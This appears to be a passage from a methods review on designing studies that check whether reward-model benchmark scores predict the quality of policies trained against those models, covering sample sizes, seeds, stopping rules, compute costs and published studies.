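The decision determines which reward models belong in the study and which result matters.

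| Decision | Reward models to include | Result that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reject bad reward models | Ordinary successes and failures, with many near the proposed cutoff | Share of rejected reward models that would have trained a good policy |
| Choose a finished checkpoint | Reward models that a developer would seriously consider | Quality lost by taking the top scorer |
| Choose a recipe | Several recipes, each applied to many base models | How often the higher-scoring recipe trains the better policy |

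To test whether a low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model, a study needs enough models that score low for realistic reasons, such as too little data or a bad learning rate, rather than reversed preferences. In the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, none of the three low scorers trained a policy as good as those on the plateau. But even if 63% of all such low scorers could do so, a sample of three would include none of them 5% of the time. If a study tested 30 low scorers and found no exceptions, the same calculation would put the upper limit on the share of exceptions at about 10%.

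To test whether a benchmark ranks recipes correctly, the researcher should compare reward models built on the same base model, so that differences between base models aren't mistaken for differences between recipes. If recipe A scores three points higher than recipe B on the benchmark, the researcher checks whether A's reward model also trains a better policy, then repeats the comparison on other base models.

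Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify generalising from benchmark items to new ones: the items are independent of the models tested, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. A validation study has to meet similar conditions for its reward models, and independence is the hardest to meet. Suppose that benchmark scores correlate at 0.7 between two reward models with the same base, and that the quality of their policies also correlates at 0.7. In a study with two reward models per base, 60 reward models then provide roughly as much information as $60/(1 + 0.7 \times 0.7) \approx 40$ unrelated ones. Adding new bases is therefore more informative than adding variants of one base. The 60 reward models would need 30 bases, which is realistic because Ahrabian and colleagues built reward models from 40 chat models.

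### Use several policies and training methods

Every reward model should train every policy, so that the study can separate generally good reward models from good matches. For reward model $i$, policy $j$ and run $s$, the final quality is

$$y_{ijs} = \mu_j + a_i + w_{ij} + e_{ijs}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the average result for that policy, $a_i$ is how good the reward model is across all policies, $w_{ij}$ is the effect of that particular match, and $e_{ijs}$ is noise from the training run. A benchmark that ignores the policy can at best measure $a_i$ perfectly. Within one policy, its correlation with the result of a single run can't then be expected to exceed

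$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_w^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

If the three variances were 4, 4 and 1 (invented numbers), the limit would be 0.67. Better test items couldn't raise it, so benchmark builders would have to start testing reward models on the policy's own answers.

A reasonable minimum would be three policies from different lineages, each trained with both a reinforcement learning method and DPO. A reward model from a different lineage than the policy often uses a different tokenizer, so the researcher would also need software to convert text between the two tokenizers.

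### Repeat some runs and fix the stopping rule

The study needs repeated training runs with each reward model, because a single run can disagree with the benchmark by chance. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing only the random seed of a GRPO run moved one score by 1.3 to 2.8 points. One seed showed an improvement that the two seeds together did not establish. Noise can also be much smaller. In *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on image editing, three runs with the same reward model produced average gains of 0.95 and 0.48 on two tests, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.04. Noise depends on the task and method, so each study has to measure it for its own setup.

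The researcher also has to decide in advance when policy training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two 4-billion-parameter reward models that reason before their verdict, one trained further as a judge and one used off the shelf. The policy trained with the first peaked at a rating of 803, higher than the best result with the second. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, and the other policy was at 542. Which reward model ranks higher therefore depends on whether the comparison uses each policy's best checkpoint or the one at step 460.

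A fair study would report both comparisons and use separate prompts for choosing the best checkpoint and measuring the final result. Each reward model should get the same number of tuning runs and the same options for KL penalty and learning rate. The researcher should also put all the reward models' scores on a common scale, unless the aim is to test how developers fare without this step.

### Measure the outcome separately

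The final tests should share no prompts, labels or judges with the benchmark (see the discussion of contamination). They should also measure the quality the developer wants. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that higher reward model accuracy on its hardest chat comparisons is associated with policies that are less biased towards length and formatting. This is useful evidence about style, but a policy without this bias can still give poor answers.

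Ideally, the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the policy will receive. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of language model benchmarks used any random sampling of items. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 prompts and 1 point with 2,500. Comparisons between policies are usually more precise than this, because all the policies answer the same prompts.

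### How many reward models?

The number of reward models needed to detect a correlation $\rho$ is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}\right)^2 + 3.$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true correlation is zero, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance (the study's power) of detecting a true correlation of $\rho$. For $\rho = 0.5$, the denominator is 0.549 and the study needs about 29 reward models. It needs about 85 for $\rho = 0.3$ and about 10 for $\rho = 0.8$.

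These sample sizes are enough to show that a correlation isn't zero, but not to measure it precisely. If 29 reward models show a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.73. Showing that one measure predicts better than another takes more reward models. If two measures correlate at 0.8 with each other, and one correlates with final quality at 0.7 and the other at 0.5, it takes about 50 reward models to detect the difference.

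Noise in the training runs raises the requirement further. Suppose a benchmark would correlate at 0.5 with a noise-free outcome, but a single run has a reliability of 0.5. The researcher can add reward models or repeat runs:

| Runs per reward model | Expected correlation | Reward models needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 45 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 40 | 120 |

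If reward models are easy to obtain, training one policy against each of 60 reward models is more efficient than training three against each of 40. A few repeated runs are enough to estimate the noise. Training more policies against the same 60 reward models shows whether the result holds for other policies, but it doesn't increase the sample of reward models.

### Test the measure on new reward models

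A researcher who compares many measures should use some of the reward models to choose one and the rest to test it. Reward models with the same base model should all go in the same group, since otherwise the test group would contain near copies of the models used to choose the measure.

The analysis plan should also specify the exact calculation. Zhu set four hypotheses and their numerical thresholds before the analysis, recorded a digital fingerprint of the data, and reported the two tests that failed. But the plan didn't specify the prediction method for the fourth hypothesis, and the result depended on that choice. For reward models, the plan should say whether the study will calculate a Pearson or a rank correlation, and whether it will include very bad reward models.

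### What would it cost?

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a GRPO run of 90 steps with a batch size of 512 and eight answers per prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, the run produces $512 \times 8 \times 90 = 368{,}640$ answers. Answers could be up to 12,000 tokens long. If we assume they average 3,000, the run generates roughly 1.1 billion tokens.

Suppose the policy and a scalar reward model each have 8 billion parameters. Each token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter to generate, 2 to score, 2 to compare with the starting policy for the KL penalty, and 6 to train on. The total is about $10^{20}$ operations, which would take about 300 hours on a GPU that averages $10^{14}$ useful operations per second. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. If the batch size counts answers instead of prompts, the estimate falls to an eighth.

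A study with 60 reward models, three policies and two training methods needs 360 runs. Two extra runs for five reward models in each of the six combinations of policy and training method bring the total to 420 runs, or about 126,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, the study would cost about $315,000. This is probably an overestimate because DPO usually costs less than reinforcement learning.

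Even this study would have limited power. If the 60 reward models come in pairs from 30 base models and a single run has a reliability of 0.5, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation within each combination of policy and method only if the true correlation is at least about 0.6.

Human judgement would add a lot. Frick and colleagues collected about 2,000 votes per policy, and each vote compared two policies. At that rate, rating 360 policies would take about 366,000 votes. A more realistic plan would be to collect about 61,000 votes for the 60 policies in one combination and use other measures for the rest.

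### Cheaper designs

Training smaller policies is the simplest way to save money. With a 1-billion-parameter policy and the same 8-billion-parameter reward models, the estimate above falls from 300 to about 80 GPU-hours per run, most of them for scoring. But a small policy writes different answers from a large one, so a reward model may be more or less useful for training it. The researcher could train small policies against all 60 reward models and large policies against 15 of them, then check whether the two sets of results agree.

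Another option is to predict the trained policy without training it. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, do this by combining policies that were trained from the same starting policy $\pi_0$ on other rewards. They score a small set of answers with the new reward and use regression to find weights $\alpha_k$. The combined policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\prod_k \left(\frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha_k}.$$

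For example, suppose training made an answer twice as likely under one policy and eight times as likely under another. With weights of 0.5 each, the combined policy makes it $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{8} = 4$ times as likely, before rescaling. In practice, the method combines the probabilities one token at a time, which only approximates this formula.

If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones and every policy is the best possible for its reward, the formula gives exactly the right policy. In experiments with such combined rewards, the prediction errors were often about as large as the differences between two reinforcement learning runs. For other rewards, Hamidieh and colleagues calculate a coverage score that indicates in advance whether the existing policies are enough.

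Most of their language experiments used a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so larger policies still need testing. A bigger worry for validating benchmarks is that the method can only combine changes that earlier training produced. If a reward model has a flaw that shows up only when a policy is trained against it, the method will probably not predict the resulting fall in quality. It could still help researchers choose which reward models to test with a full training run.

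Laboratories could also pool their results. Five studies of nine reward models each, combined using Fisher's z-transformation, give an average correlation as precise as one study of 33 reward models. The pooled results would cover more policies and recipes than one laboratory is likely to try. But laboratories use different tests and stopping rules, and may not publish failed runs. They would have to register each run before seeing its result and report at least one common outcome.

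Laboratories should share the result for each reward model, not just a correlation. Combining the overall correlations from the four main training experiments discussed earlier gives 0.67, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.82. This uses 0.71 for Frick and colleagues, their figure for overall accuracy. The combined figure mixes different benchmarks and outcomes, and it hides the plateau among good reward models.

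### Measures that fit the decision

A developer who picks one of ten reward models wants to know how good the resulting policy will be. If scores and outcomes are jointly normal, the expected gain over choosing at random is

$$\text{gain} = r\, m_n\, \sigma_y,$$

where $r$ is the validity coefficient, $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of outcomes among the candidates, and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, as in the best-of-N formula. For ten candidates, it is 1.54. With a validity of 0.5, the gain is $0.5 \times 1.54 = 0.77$ standard deviations. A perfect benchmark would gain 1.54, so the developer also loses 0.77 standard deviations on average by not finding the best reward model.

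The value of this gain depends on how much the outcomes vary. If their standard deviation is 5 points, the gain is 3.9 points. If it is 0.4 points, as among the nine good matched reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment, the gain would be only 0.3 points even if the validity were 0.5. A developer who has the budget for three training runs could instead train against the three top-scoring reward models and keep the best policy, which would gain about 1.3 standard deviations if the final tests were accurate.

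The following table, calculated from published results, compares three decision-based measures with the correlation. The first column uses accuracy on PPE's human votes, and the other two use RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results.

| | PPE, 9 reward models | RewardBench 2, all 17 | RewardBench 2, 9 good matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.72 | −0.26 |
| Pairs in the right order, excluding ties | 27 of 35 | 59 of 134 | 13 of 35 |
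| Quality lost by taking the top scorer | 0 rating points | 6.2 test points | 0.9 test points |
| Gain over choosing at random | 26 rating points | −2.6 test points | −0.3 test points |

The correlations in the first two columns are almost the same, but the benchmarks would have led to different decisions. PPE's top scorer trained the best policy, while RewardBench 2's trained a worse policy than a random choice would have on average. RewardBench 2 also put more than half of the pairs in the wrong order. Each top-scorer result depends on a single choice, so a study should average over many random sets of ten candidates.

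The benchmark should also beat simple rules that require no testing, such as picking the largest model. Suppose final quality has a correlation of 0.4 with model size and 0.5 with benchmark score. With ten candidates, choosing by score instead of size would improve final quality by only 0.15 standard deviations on average.

Choosing the largest reward model is sometimes a good rule. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that the largest reward model tested on a 7-billion-parameter policy gave the best chat results after controlling for style. The 72-billion-parameter reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics test than the 7-billion-parameter one, although coding results differed by less than 1%. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, however, the rule would have led to a policy rated 44 points below the one chosen using PPE's human votes.

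*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports another exception, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained a better policy than an 8-billion-parameter judge of the same type. The larger judge was accurate on fixed answers, but late in training it gave almost the same reward to all four answers in each of the eight groups examined.

In Malik and colleagues' experiment, choosing any decent reward model that shared the policy's base model and training prompts would have been a better rule than choosing the top scorer on the benchmark. Policies trained with the nine such reward models averaged 60.1, compared with 54.5 for the top scorer. A study that compares benchmarks only with random choice would not show how well this rule works.

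### How the published studies compare

None of the published experiments that trained policies reached 29 reward models.

| Study | Reward models | Requirements met | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Same training procedure for all; blind human votes | One policy, one method; many measures compared on the same nine |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Known true reward; several KL penalties | All reward models share a base |
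| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 17 | Wide range of scores; matched and mismatched bases | One policy; checkpoints chosen with the outcome tests |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Same reward models under best-of-N and PPO | Very small sample; benchmark and outcome share a standard |
| Razin and colleagues, first experiment | 6 | Three runs per reward model | Small sample; one reward model is artificial |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Four policies; three runs each | Small policies; one method |
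| Kim and colleagues | 14 | Public reward models; PPO results | Mathematics only; 16 designs compared on the same 14 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO results on eight tests | One policy; result depends on three reward models |
| Zhou and colleagues, PRMB | Probably 9 | Four models to write the answers | No policy training; benchmark and outcome share a standard |
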